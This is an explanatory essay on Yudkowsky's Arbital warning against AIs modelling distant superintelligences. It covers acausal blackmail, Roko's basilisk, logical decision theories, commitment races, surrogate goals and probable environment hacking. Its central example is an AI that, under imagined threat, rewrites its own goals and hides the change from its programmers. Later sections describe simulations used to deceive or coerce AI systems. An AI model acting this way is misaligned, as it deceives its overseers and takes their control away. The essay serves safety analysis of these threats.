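# Arbital's "Modeling distant superintelligences" and the acausal blackmail of AI systems

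## What the page says and which AI it is about

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* is a short article about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, written in about 2015 or early 2016. Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site LessWrong and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people who build a powerful AI for a limited purpose should keep it from thinking about alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences, meaning minds far more capable than any human. The danger arises when the local AI, the one that people on Earth are building, works out what such a mind would do. This can happen even though the distant superintelligence can neither reach Earth nor send a signal here.

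Yudkowsky's list of dangers includes acausal blackmail, a threat that works because the victim predicts the blackmailer's behaviour, with no message passing between them. A similar idea underlies Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. Yudkowsky does not mention the basilisk in the article.

### Arbital and the date of the article

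Arbital's founders wanted it to succeed Wikipedia. In *Arbital postmortem*, alexei recounts that Yudkowsky proposed the site in the summer of 2014, that programming began in January 2015, and that a private version opened to MIRI at the end of that year. For a long time Yudkowsky was the only person who used it seriously. He was still writing there about AI alignment, the problem of creating AI systems that it is a good idea to run, when the developer posted *What's up with Arbital?* in 2017, the year the project ended. He had written roughly a quarter of a million words for the site, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The alignment pages are therefore closer to one author's working notes than to an encyclopedia, and many are only a few paragraphs long.

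The LessWrong team and MIRI later moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong's wiki. The article is also on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. GreaterWrong, an older mirror, preserves much of Arbital.

Neighbouring pages help to date the article. Its parent is Arbital's general entry on the field, *AI alignment*, which Yudkowsky (2015) began on 26 March 2015. By 28 December of that year, Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* named distant alien civilizations and superintelligences as something one might want an AI not to model. Three days later, Yudkowsky (2015) was already well into an argument with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about AIs of limited purpose. Yudkowsky last edited the article's only child page, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, on 9 March 2016. These dates don't establish the exact day, and an editor can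 attach a child page to its parent at any time, but the article most likely dates from the winter of 2015–16 or the months just before it.

### The warning

Yudkowsky opens by saying that we almost certainly do not want our AI to think about, or try to model, alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences or beings able to run simulations. He makes an exception for an AI that we are extremely confident is robust and has values that match ours.

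He then lists four dangers. The AI might in effect simulate a hostile superintelligence inside itself, which might then break out. The AI might come to believe that it is probably living in a simulation, where the simulating mind decides what really causes its experiences. It might submit to blackmail. It might also commit mindcrime, Arbital's word for harm to conscious beings that exist only inside an AI's computations. A detailed model of an alien civilization could contain such beings.

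The page gives a worked example only for the blackmail. In it, the AI models a paperclip maximizer, a stock figure in this literature whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. The AI concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals to fill the universe with paperclips and then hides the change from its programmers.

Yudkowsky knows of no task that requires a "non-Sovereign" AI to think about distant superintelligences, so he proposes designing the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He admits that this takes work, because a capable reasoner would naturally be curious about aliens, for instance when considering the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many planets shows no sign of other civilizations. The designers would have to keep the AI from pursuing this factual question and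 also remove its incentive to pursue it, since knowing more tends to help with almost any goal.

The premise is weaker than it may look, because "no known task" covers only the tasks Yudkowsky had thought of, and he doesn't argue that such a task could not exist. He is also tentative about the remedy, which he describes as something "it seems like we should probably" do.

### Genies and Sovereigns

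Which machines the advice covers depends on the meaning of "Sovereign". The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which an online reading group discussed in the notes *Superintelligence 15*. In Bostrom's usage, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Arbital adopted both terms, but its own name for the genie is Task AGI (artificial general intelligence). Its *Strategic AGI typology* describes the fully autonomous kind as an AI "intended to neither require nor accept further direction".

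In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a typical order for a genie: paint all the cars on Earth pink. A safe genie paints the cars and stops. It does not paint everything else pink to be sure of catching every car, run over people in the way, or gather more resources than the job needs.

Yudkowsky hoped that genies would be easier to make safe. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons for this. A genie can ask its users questions before and during the work. Its tasks have an end, so it need not be as powerful as possible, and its designers can try to limit its abilities to what the tasks require. Describing "cure cancer" without side effects is also probably simpler than describing everything that people value. The approach is expected to reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the discussion below that entry,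 Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than 50 per cent that a Sovereign is much harder to build.

He does not explain in the article why a Sovereign is exempt from the ban, but the definitions suggest two reasons. First, a Sovereign decides for itself what is good in the long run, which could depend on what else exists in the universe, while a genie told to paint cars doesn't need a view about aliens. Second, nobody sensible would switch on a Sovereign without extreme confidence in its values, and the article's first sentence already lifts the ban when there is such confidence.

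In a comment on the article, Christiano called the worry about simulated superintelligences "really unconcerning". Yudkowsky replied with a further reason for the worry. He had in mind an AI with limited preferences that already has enough computing power to be extremely dangerous. Such a genie does only a fraction of what it could, because its preferences restrain it. If it thinks deeply about hostile minds, it may come to contain a smaller mind without that restraint. The genie's own restraint is of little help once another mind inside it can use its full strength.

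All this assumes that the first powerful AIs will be genies, and Christiano doubted that they should be. He argued that a machine that consults people over every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that predicts what instructions a person would give and acts on the prediction. The main new catastrophic risk he could see in this design was that the AI might think it was in a simulation. Christiano had dismissed one item on Yudkowsky's list, but Yudkowsky credits him with observing another, the simulation problem, in a security context, after a less general suggestion from Rolf Nelson.

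That risk depends on the AI's preference framework. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Preference framework* defines this as a fixed algorithm that determines which final outcomes an agent prefers, and that may update as it does so. The term is broader than "utility function", a rule that gives every outcome a number. For example, an agent might follow one utility function while a switch is off and another after someone presses it. Its preference framework would include both utility functions and the switch.

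The detail matters for a genie because somebody has to give it orders. In a design that Yudkowsky calls DWIM ("do what I mean"), the AI identifies the programmers in its environment, models them, and cares about what they really wanted. Its goals then depend on its beliefs about who is causing the keystrokes it receives. If those beliefs change, the AI works for somebody else, even though nobody has touched its code. An AI whose goals didn't refer to the causes of its input would not have this weakness.

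Other Arbital pages on limited AIs take the warning for granted. One describes the behaviorist genie, an AI whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. The page lists modelling distant adversarial superintelligences among the difficulties this restriction might avoid, along with mindcrime and manipulation of the programmers. An epistemic exclusion is a more general limit that stops an AI from modelling some chosen part of reality or allows it only restricted models there. Both entries are under *Task-directed AGI*. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also lists the subject among the things that may follow once an AI can model other agents' psychology. The reasoning behind these list entries is in the article and its child page.

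### Logical decision theory and the copy dilemma

In the article's last sentence, Yudkowsky writes that the scenario poses no danger to the extent that an agent cannot model a dangerous other mind or cannot consider "logical decision theories".

A decision theory is an account of what makes a choice rational. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard test case in which two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. LessWrong uses the following payoffs.

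| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $10, the other $10 | You get $0, the other $15 |
| You defect | You get $15, the other $0 | You get $1, the other $1 |

Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you in the same situation. Under causal decision theory, the most widely held view among specialists, you choose the act with the best physical effects. Your act has no effect on what the copy does in the other room, so you treat the copy's move as already settled and give it some probability *p* of being "cooperate". Cooperating is then worth 10*p* dollars on average, and defecting is worth 15*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 14*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 4*p* + 1 dollars more, which is positive for any *p*, so you defect. The copy does the same calculation and also defects, and you each leave with $1.

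Both players knew from the start that they would make the same move, so only two of the four outcomes in the table can occur. Either each gets $10 or each gets $1. A logical decision theorist chooses between those two, and cooperates.

Arbital's *Logical decision theories* states the principle as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." Two pocket calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum because both carry out the same computation, although neither affects the other. On the logical view, you and your copy also carry out the same computation, and you decide what answer it gives wherever it runs. Logical decision theories include timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed, updateless decision theory, from the cryptographer Wei Dai, and the later functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

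Someone could also cooperate with a copy because their own cooperation is good evidence that the copy will cooperate. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which LessWrong contrasts with causal decision theory using an example about a cat. Suppose that a parasite makes infected people fonder of cats. The cat in front of you is certainly healthy, but petting it would be a sign that you already carry the parasite. An evidential reasoner doesn't pet the cat, to avoid getting evidence of infection. A causal reasoner pets it, since petting it cannot cause an infection. The logical principle also leads to petting the cat, because the infection does not depend on the output of the decision algorithm. The principle requires the other event to depend on the same computation as the choice, so correlation alone is not enough.

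People disagree about how much of this is worked out. At least one version runs as code. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes simple programs that reason about one another and reach mutual cooperation without falling into an endless loop. The general theory has a gap, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*. To weigh an option you did not take, you must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out probabilities under an impossible supposition. They present this as the main open question for their theory.

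For distant superintelligences, the important step is extending the reasoning about copies to predictions. If I model you accurately enough, my model gives the same answers as your decision algorithm, and a logical decision theorist in your place will take that into account, however far apart we are in space or time. Two such agents could in principle strike a bargain across galaxies if each knew enough about how the other decides, and one might threaten the other in the same way.

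The article's exemption is therefore too broad. An AI that cannot model dangerous minds at all is safe from the hostile ones on Yudkowsky's list. An AI that only lacks knowledge of logical decision theory is much less protected, because it could still simulate a hostile mind in enough detail for that mind to break out, or fill a model of an alien planet with beings that suffer. The word "consider" also covers more than it seems to. On Yudkowsky's account, an AI can be misled about its surroundings just by expecting distant minds to use a logical decision theory, even if it is itself a strict causal reasoner, the kind that defects against its own copy.

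## Blackmail by a mind that the AI only imagines

The paperclip example takes up one sentence on Arbital, but it has several steps, and each makes demands on the victim or the blackmailer.

For the blackmail to work, the local AI must first model a distant paperclip maximizer in enough detail to predict how it would respond to the AI's choice. A vague belief that hostile minds probably exist is not enough, because it includes no specific demand or penalty.

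The AI then predicts a threat. For the threat to be real, the maximizer must have modelled the local AI, or at least the sort of AI that young civilizations tend to build, since it will never receive a message from Earth. It must also be able to use the resources within its reach to do something the AI would hate. Yudkowsky doesn't specify what, but making simulated people suffer is one possibility. The maximizer must also have something to gain. It does if it values paperclips everywhere, including ones near Earth that it will never see, but not if it cares only about its own galaxy.

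Next the AI gives in. To do this, it must make decisions in a way that yields to threats and be able to rewrite its own goals. The maximizer demands secrecy because programmers who noticed the change would presumably shut the AI down. Someone who pays an ordinary blackmailer keeps their old goals and may later go to the police. But once the AI has rewritten its goals to want paperclips, it has its own reasons to keep hiding, so the maximizer needs it to give in only once.

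### Roko's basilisk

People had argued over a threat of this kind about five years earlier. In July 2010, as LessWrong recounts, a user called Roko posted an argument about an AI built on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue human goals on its own while leaving room for moral progress. Roko reasoned that such an AI, being highly moral, would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Its most likely targets would be people who had thought about the argument, because they were better placed to simulate the AI. Roko concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, rather than urging people to obey it.

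The reasoning is easier to follow with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice must choose whether to leave a large sum of money for Bob, who will come into existence only after she has chosen. She knows his source code exactly and is certain that he will exist. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him the money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Bob is a causal reasoner, Alice can ignore the threat, because she can see from his code that he will recognize that her choice is over and that punishing her gains him nothing. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat Alice's accurate model of him as a copy of his own code running in her head. Their decisions are then linked, like those of the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, and his threat seems able to influence her before he exists. The paperclip example has the same structure, with the agents in different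 galaxies instead of different centuries.

Yudkowsky answered Roko angrily, telling him in capitals never to think in detail about superintelligences that might be deciding whether to blackmail him. He argued that only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He also thought there was an obvious equilibrium in which people make beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, but he said people should avoid thinking about distant blackmailers until somebody could prove that formally. The Arbital article gives the same advice for an AI.

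Yudkowsky then deleted Roko's post and its discussion, and banned the topic for several years. Outsiders naturally concluded that LessWrong users believed in the basilisk. RationalWiki, a site devoted mainly to debunking pseudoscience, spread this idea, and its editors took Roko's argument to be an advertisement for Yudkowsky's AI programme. A 2014 article in *Slate* repeated that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the argument's premises.

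According to LessWrong's own account, commenters broadly rejected the argument at the time. Outside critics have produced no evidence that users generally believed it, other than the ban itself, and a moderator's deletion is poor evidence of what users thought. However, the site has an interest in the matter, and the ban made good evidence hard to collect. Roko did report that one person at the institute that later became MIRI had terrible nightmares about the idea.

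On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky defended the deletion as the obvious procedure for information that might harm whoever reads it. In a fuller account there, he wrote that he had been shocked that a man would think he had found an idea that would get people tortured and then post it on the public internet. He had never believed that an AI built on CEV would do such a thing. He feared that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because no reader stood to gain from any of the variants. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish.

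The episode also bears on whether the Arbital warning was worth publishing. Christiano argued in a comment on the Arbital page that AI researchers would dismiss such concerns as crazy, and that raising poorly supported ones would make it harder to raise well-supported ones that also sound crazy. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not prioritize this concern when addressing people who already had trouble taking the field seriously.

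### What protects a human and may not protect an AI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that making the basilisk work would mean overcoming "some pretty huge obstacles". He withheld some of them in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could exploit. The obstacles he described protect a very capable AI much less than they protect people, for whom they work rather well.

One obstacle is that the blackmailer gains nothing by carrying out the threat afterwards. Punishing people later cannot cause them to have acted differently, and it uses up resources. Yudkowsky conceded that this objection relies on causal decision theory, and that most theories that recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken it. Whether it holds therefore depends on how the blackmailer makes decisions, not on how intelligent the victim is, so it doesn't protect an AI that models a distant logical decision theorist.

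A blackmailer would also much rather bluff, since its best outcome is for the victim to believe the threat and give in without the blackmailer ever using resources on punishment. A human can't tell a bluff from a real threat, and so has good reason to disregard both. An AI able to examine the distant mind's decision procedure could tell them apart. That makes bluffing useless, but it also makes a sincere threat believable, so the AI's greater ability leaves it more vulnerable to blackmail.

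Finally, Yudkowsky knew of nobody on Earth, himself included, who could set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried, because they would have to know too much about the other mind. A capable AI might know more, but its task is still hard. It cannot observe the distant mind, so it has to work out from physics and general theory which minds exist and how they decide, and it can't expect to follow every thought of something cleverer than itself. It might not need to, since it only needs to know whether that mind punishes refusal, and a policy can be much simpler than the mind that adopts it.

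Rival blackmailers give the AI some protection that doesn't depend on its ignorance. If one distant mind demands a universe of paperclips and another demands staples, the AI cannot satisfy both. It has reason to obey one of them only if it thinks that mind is more likely to exist or is making a worse threat. But an AI with a good theory of which minds are common might be able to rank the blackmailers.

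### When a threat pays

The blackmailer's incentive fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance, in the blackmailer's estimate, that the victim complies, *d* what the blackmailer gains from compliance, and *k* what it costs to punish a refusal. If the blackmailer always carries out its threats, making one pays only when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *k*,

which is the same as *p* > *k* / (*d* + *k*). With a gain of 100 and a cost of 10, the threat pays once the chance of compliance passes about 9 per cent. Against a victim with a known policy of refusal, *p* is zero, the left side vanishes, and the threat is a pure loss. A victim that never models the blackmailer has the same effect on the sum, because a threat it has never thought of cannot change what it does. Yudkowsky's comment of 2010 contains a further idea, that a friendly AI should cancel out whatever blackmailed people do. That would reduce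 *d* to zero.

The inequality also implies that refusal may have to be very firm to deter threats. A superintelligence with a galaxy's resources might need very little of them to punish, and might hope to gain a great deal. If *k* is a millionth of *d*, a chance of compliance of about one in a million is enough to make the threat worthwhile. If the blackmailer cannot tell AIs that would refuse from those that would comply, *p* is an average over both, so a few that comply can bring threats on the rest. Refusal gives no protection against a mind that enjoys punishing, for which *k* is negative.

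Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage each to her and her victim if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. Since she stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, she should go ahead only if she is about 99.9 per cent sure of the money.

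Causal and evidential reasoners both pay when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and targets them. An agent following functional decision theory compares policies instead. If its policy were to pay, it would get a letter and lose $1,000, but the blackmailer sends no letter to an agent that would refuse. It therefore refuses, and would still refuse if a letter arrived.

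That holds for an imperfect predictor too, up to a point. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so the agent refuses. The balance tips at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, above which it pays. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which it pays, apparently a slip for 0.11, since at 0.011 per cent refusing would cost only $110.)

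So functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat only when the blackmailer's error rate is below the harm from complying divided by the harm threatened. If the threatened harm is a million times worse than complying, the agent should refuse only if the blackmailer makes fewer than one such mistake in a million. Mechanical blackmail is also an easy case for the victim because the blackmailer has so much to lose, while a paperclip maximizer on the far side of the universe risks much less.

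### If rational agents ignore blackmail, why warn?

Yudkowsky wrote that, under the decision theories he helped to develop, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats", a remark that RationalWiki preserves in its article *Roko's basilisk*. This is a good objection to his warning, because if the AI is rational it will refuse, distant minds will know that it refuses, and it can safely think about aliens.

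Nobody has written down a decision theory that provably resists blackmail. According to LessWrong, the best general response to blackmail appears to be a credible commitment never to give in. Updateless decision theory supports such a commitment because it chooses the best overall policy before considering the situation at hand. But that theory isn't fully formal, and no one has precisely defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. No one has shown that logical decision theories do give in, either. Designers therefore have no proven theory to install, and the first powerful AI may make decisions in some cruder way. Keeping it from modelling blackmailers doesn't require solving decision theory, though it has its own difficulties.

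An AI that can modify itself may still choose to remain easy to blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code and threatens to release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. Before the researcher decides whether to go ahead, the AI can modify itself so that it can never pay. It should do so, because the researcher could predict the change from the original code and would drop the plan. A causal reasoner, however, treats the researcher's prediction as fixed. If it expects the researcher to go ahead anyway, the modification only increases its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It therefore declines, and would pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified.

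A distant superintelligence is in much the same position as this researcher. It reasons about the kind of AI that a civilization first builds, so a repair the AI makes later helps only if the AI was already the kind that would make it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that policy selection alone doesn't solve the problem, because the AI also has to recognize that its choice and the prediction depend on the same computation. They found no fully satisfactory way to formalize that.

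### Commitment races

Even a sound policy of refusal may fail if the other side has committed itself first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that care only about the consequences of their acts as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might yield and yield to any credible threat. Such an agent wants to commit itself as early as possible, before it learns what others have committed to. "Early" here means early in the agent's own reasoning, so two minds that never meet can still race to commit. The agent that thinks less before committing may win, but it may also commit to something foolish.

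This means that *p* in the incentive inequality no longer restrains the blackmailer. A mind that committed itself to punishing refusal before asking who would refuse no longer weighs the cost. It may have guessed that most of its victims would give in, and the few that don't are punished anyway. Defensive commitments can also clash with each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely but use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they are locked into all-out war. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

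Yudkowsky's answer uses the ultimatum game, in which two players share a sum only if they agree on the split. Suppose there is $10 to divide, he thinks $5 each is fair, and the other player has committed to demanding $6. He accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so demanding $6 earns them less than asking for $5 would. This is true however early they committed. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly under 5/9.

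With this approach, a demand of $6 leaves both players with nothing about one time in six, but that is far milder than Kokotajlo's war. The approach also requires a view of what is fair. For a pure threat like the paperclip maximizer's, where the victim owes nothing, the corresponding answer is to refuse outright. Yudkowsky expects the reasoning to carry over to all such cases, but he has not proved it.

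In April 2025, the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) used almost the same example as Arbital. In it, a friendly superintelligence simulates alternative histories, finds a paperclip maximizer in one of them, and learns that it will torture people who don't make paperclips. The author proposed that the superintelligence commit to refusing, and to some retaliation, before it simulates anybody, and argued that there is no real hurry because a mind can wait to look at the other side until it has decided what to do.

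In disputes over how to divide something, the post recommends demands that leave a little room and punishments that grow with the overlap between the claims. Suppose two sides each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Each first cuts the other back to 49, then destroys half a point more for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. They end with 47 per cent each, so the misjudgement destroys 6 per cent of the pie rather than all of it.

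Within days the author had doubts. Before it had finished committing, a mind might by accident imagine the other side accurately enough to come under its influence. A worse flaw was that a refuser could add an exception and yield to any opponent that had bound itself irrevocably without knowing of the exception. The exception spares the refuser punishment and seems harmless, because such opponents cannot have acted on it. But if refusers reason this way, opponents gain by committing early and blindly, and the race to commit starts again. The author still thought the scheme might keep small overlaps from ending in disaster, but withdrew the claim that resisting such influence is easy.

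More ordinary bargaining between AIs raises the same difficulty. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the ability to make binding commitments could help AI agents trust one another, but it may also make extortion easier by making their threats credible. Some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to let a machine make the decision.

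Some researchers have therefore looked for a defence that doesn't depend on refusing. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the AI's owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The owner makes the AI care just as much about the rival burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

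They tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. Simply explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The experiments measured whether a model treats the two kinds of threat alike, not whether a policy of refusal would hold.

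The idea dates from unpublished work that Oesterheld did in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar, according to the group's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The group now works on a broader class of changes to bargaining that leave every party better off without requiring them to agree on what is fair. In the group's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) warns that AIs or the people directing them might lock in incompatible commitments first.

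A surrogate goal would do little against the paperclip maximizer, even if the maximizer could somehow verify that the local AI had one. Surrogate goals limit the damage when a victim refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat. But in Yudkowsky's example the local AI complies, and its builders lose control of it without knowing.

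## Simulated copies, hostile models and suffering models

Another danger on Yudkowsky's list involves no threat, so an AI that refuses every threat could be vulnerable to it. The AI still tries to do what its programmers want, but it now believes its programmers are someone else.

### Probable environment hacking

Yudkowsky describes the attack on the article's child page. It starts from a design like DWIM, in which the AI serves whoever it believes is producing the keystrokes it receives. Normally, the AI's best explanation is that somebody in the building is typing.

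Suppose that a distant superintelligence runs many copies of this AI and gives them the same keystrokes and camera images that the real one would receive. The copies needn't be exact, as long as the AI cannot tell by examining itself whether it is one of them. If the AI believes that the copies exist, it will conclude that it is probably in a simulation, because most AIs in its position are. The superintelligence produces the keystrokes in the simulation and decides everything else, including what the simulated programmers "really want". If the simulated programmers want paperclips, the AI on Earth concludes that its own programmers probably want paperclips too, and starts making them. Yudkowsky compares this to a remote root attack, in which an intruder takes full control of a computer over a network.

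With *N* indistinguishable copies and one original, and equal weight on each, the AI's chance of being the original is 1/(*N* + 1). With one copy, the chance is 1/2. With 99,999 copies, it is 1 in 100,000, so the AI is 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. An AI that acts only on the most likely explanation would start acting as if it were in a simulation once there were two copies.

No message reaches Earth, so the AI has to work out that the copies exist. Yudkowsky therefore says that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligence. Running copies in another galaxy has no physical effect on Earth, so a superintelligence that reasoned causally would see no point in it. One with a logical decision theory would treat its choice as linked to the AI's prediction of that choice, so it would run the copies to make the AI predict them. The AI foresees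 this and revises its beliefs. The superintelligence would prefer the AI to expect the copies without having to run any. The superintelligence need not exist, since an AI with a mistaken theory of what is out there could do the same damage to itself.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions:

1. The AI uses naturalized induction, which means reasoning about the causes of its inputs as a physical part of the world it is reasoning about, or something similar.
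2. It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
3. It has a preference framework that a change of belief about its surroundings can redirect.

An AI that wants diamonds, rather than whatever its operators want, fails the third condition. It might change its plans if it thought it was in a simulation, but it would still want diamonds.

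The attacker could gain the future light cone of AIs like ours, meaning everything they could ever affect, and Yudkowsky supposes that the copies would take far fewer resources than that. As an invented example, if each copy used a trillionth of the possible gain, 99,999 copies would use about a ten-millionth, and the attack would be worthwhile if its chance of success were better than one in ten million. The attacker can't see Earth, though, so it has to guess what sort of AI people here will build. Covering a million designs with 99,999 copies each would use about a tenth of the possible gain. But many civilizations may build AIs of the same design, and one set of copies would then work against all of them.

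Rivalry between attackers can help a victim of blackmail, but it doesn't help the AI here. If one superintelligence runs 99,999 simulated copies of the AI and another runs 999,999, the AI should assign a probability of about 91 per cent to being one of the second's copies. The probability that it is the original, run by its real programmers, is below one in a million.

### Nelson's proposal and its descendants

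The idea began as a way for people to protect themselves. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, that humans could use simulations to restrain a hostile AI they had no other power over. He worked out an example on the blog page that opens with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

Two programmers each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed, but the other would accidentally build a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs, gives more weight to shorter ones, and acts only to maximize its reward. Nobody can tell which programmer is which, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, the competent programmer announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will run the AIXI agent in a simulation and give it exactly the inputs it would have received if she had lost. The simulated agent will keep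 its reward only if it lets people live more or less as they like.

The agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the copy. Nelson sets the reward for a ruthless takeover of the real world at 1, and the reward for a takeover that spares people at 0.999. A ruthless takeover earns nothing in the simulation, so sparing people has the higher expected reward once the chance of being the copy is above 0.001. AIXI halves the probability it assigns to an explanation for every extra bit in the program that describes it, so it will spare people as long as the program for the simulation explanation is less than about ten bits longer than the program for the explanation without one.

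Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept this reasoning. He thought a machine might, though he considered the chance small. The philosopher Adam Elga had considered a human version in 2004. He concluded that Dr Evil, if rational, should give in to such a threat, but he was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion.

*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's revised list of ways the plan could fail, includes an AI that cannot conceive of being in a simulation. That defect would also protect a genie from Yudkowsky's attack. The list also includes an AI with a policy of ignoring coercion, but that policy would not protect the genie, because nobody has coerced it.

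Yudkowsky's draft called the attack "Christiano's Hack". Christiano asked him not to use the name. He thought the problem had been clear to several people before he wrote about it, probably including Wei Dai and presumably Roko, and he expected to suffer if the name became widely known. He approved of thinking about weird failures, but he sympathized with AI researchers who found them a distraction while more ordinary failures remained unsolved. Yudkowsky changed the name to "probable environment hacking".

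*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) returned to Nelson's use of the idea, with a much larger reward. If humanity ever builds a superintelligence that shares its values, Matolcsi wants it to simulate many civilizations on the verge of creating AI. An AI that takes over one of these simulations but leaves the humans alone gets ten real planets, while one that harms them gets at most a server to run on. A paperclip maximizer that has just taken over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in such a simulation. If it spares people, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare them if it puts the chance of simulation above 1 in 11. It must also commit to this early, before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

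Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, had objected to a similar plan because he doubted that the winners could offer enough. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, a 20 per cent guess about humanity's chances does not mean that a fifth of the branches from here succeed. If victory depends on 75 coin tosses all going humanity's way, about 4 × 10²² branches fail for each one that succeeds, and the winners would struggle to secure even one star for the losers. Soares also expected hostile AIs to want many different things, which the winners would have to guess, and he thought that the winners might prefer to keep their planets.

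Matolcsi replied that simulators can observe what each AI wants and that a few willing people could provide the resources. He also saw no reason to count branches from the present, when the outcome may be nearly settled, rather than from 200 years ago. He wrote the post mainly so that a future AI would read it and take the offer seriously. *Message to Any Future AI* is also meant for AIs to find, and it includes Nelson's argument.

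The doubt about numbers also applies to Yudkowsky's warning. Soares thinks simulations account for only a small share of the places where someone like him exists, compared with ordinary physics. If the same is true of AIs, whoever runs the simulations, the attack on a genie also fails. But a hostile mind hoping to win a whole light cone could justify running far more copies than people who want to save one planet.

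### Is the belief a mistake?

Christiano divided the problem into a weak and a strong regime. In the weak regime, the AI makes a small number of errors because it suspects that it is in a simulation, and people correct each error as it appears. They can do this through what Yudkowsky called the sense switch, an input that they operate directly and that no distant mind can reach. This limits the total damage, provided that a few errors cannot be catastrophic. Christiano considered this condition very demanding, because every prediction system in the AI could make the same error at once and keep making it until a human stepped in. He added that engineers face similar constraints for much less exotic reasons.

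In the strong regime, the AI is 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agreed that this would be dire, but he considered it a failure of learning, because the AI should have noticed the pattern after expecting a simulation and finding itself in the real world a hundred times.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose the AI starts with odds of 99,999 to 1 in favour of simulation and expects half the remaining simulators to reveal themselves at each test. Every uneventful test halves the odds, and after seventeen of them the AI thinks it is more likely to be real than not. But a competent attacker would imitate the ordinary world faithfully until the one decision it cared about, so the AI would learn nothing from the earlier tests. In a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wei Dai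 made the related point that simulators can shut down each simulation after interfering in it and start a new one from the latest state of the untouched world, so their share of the copies never shrinks.

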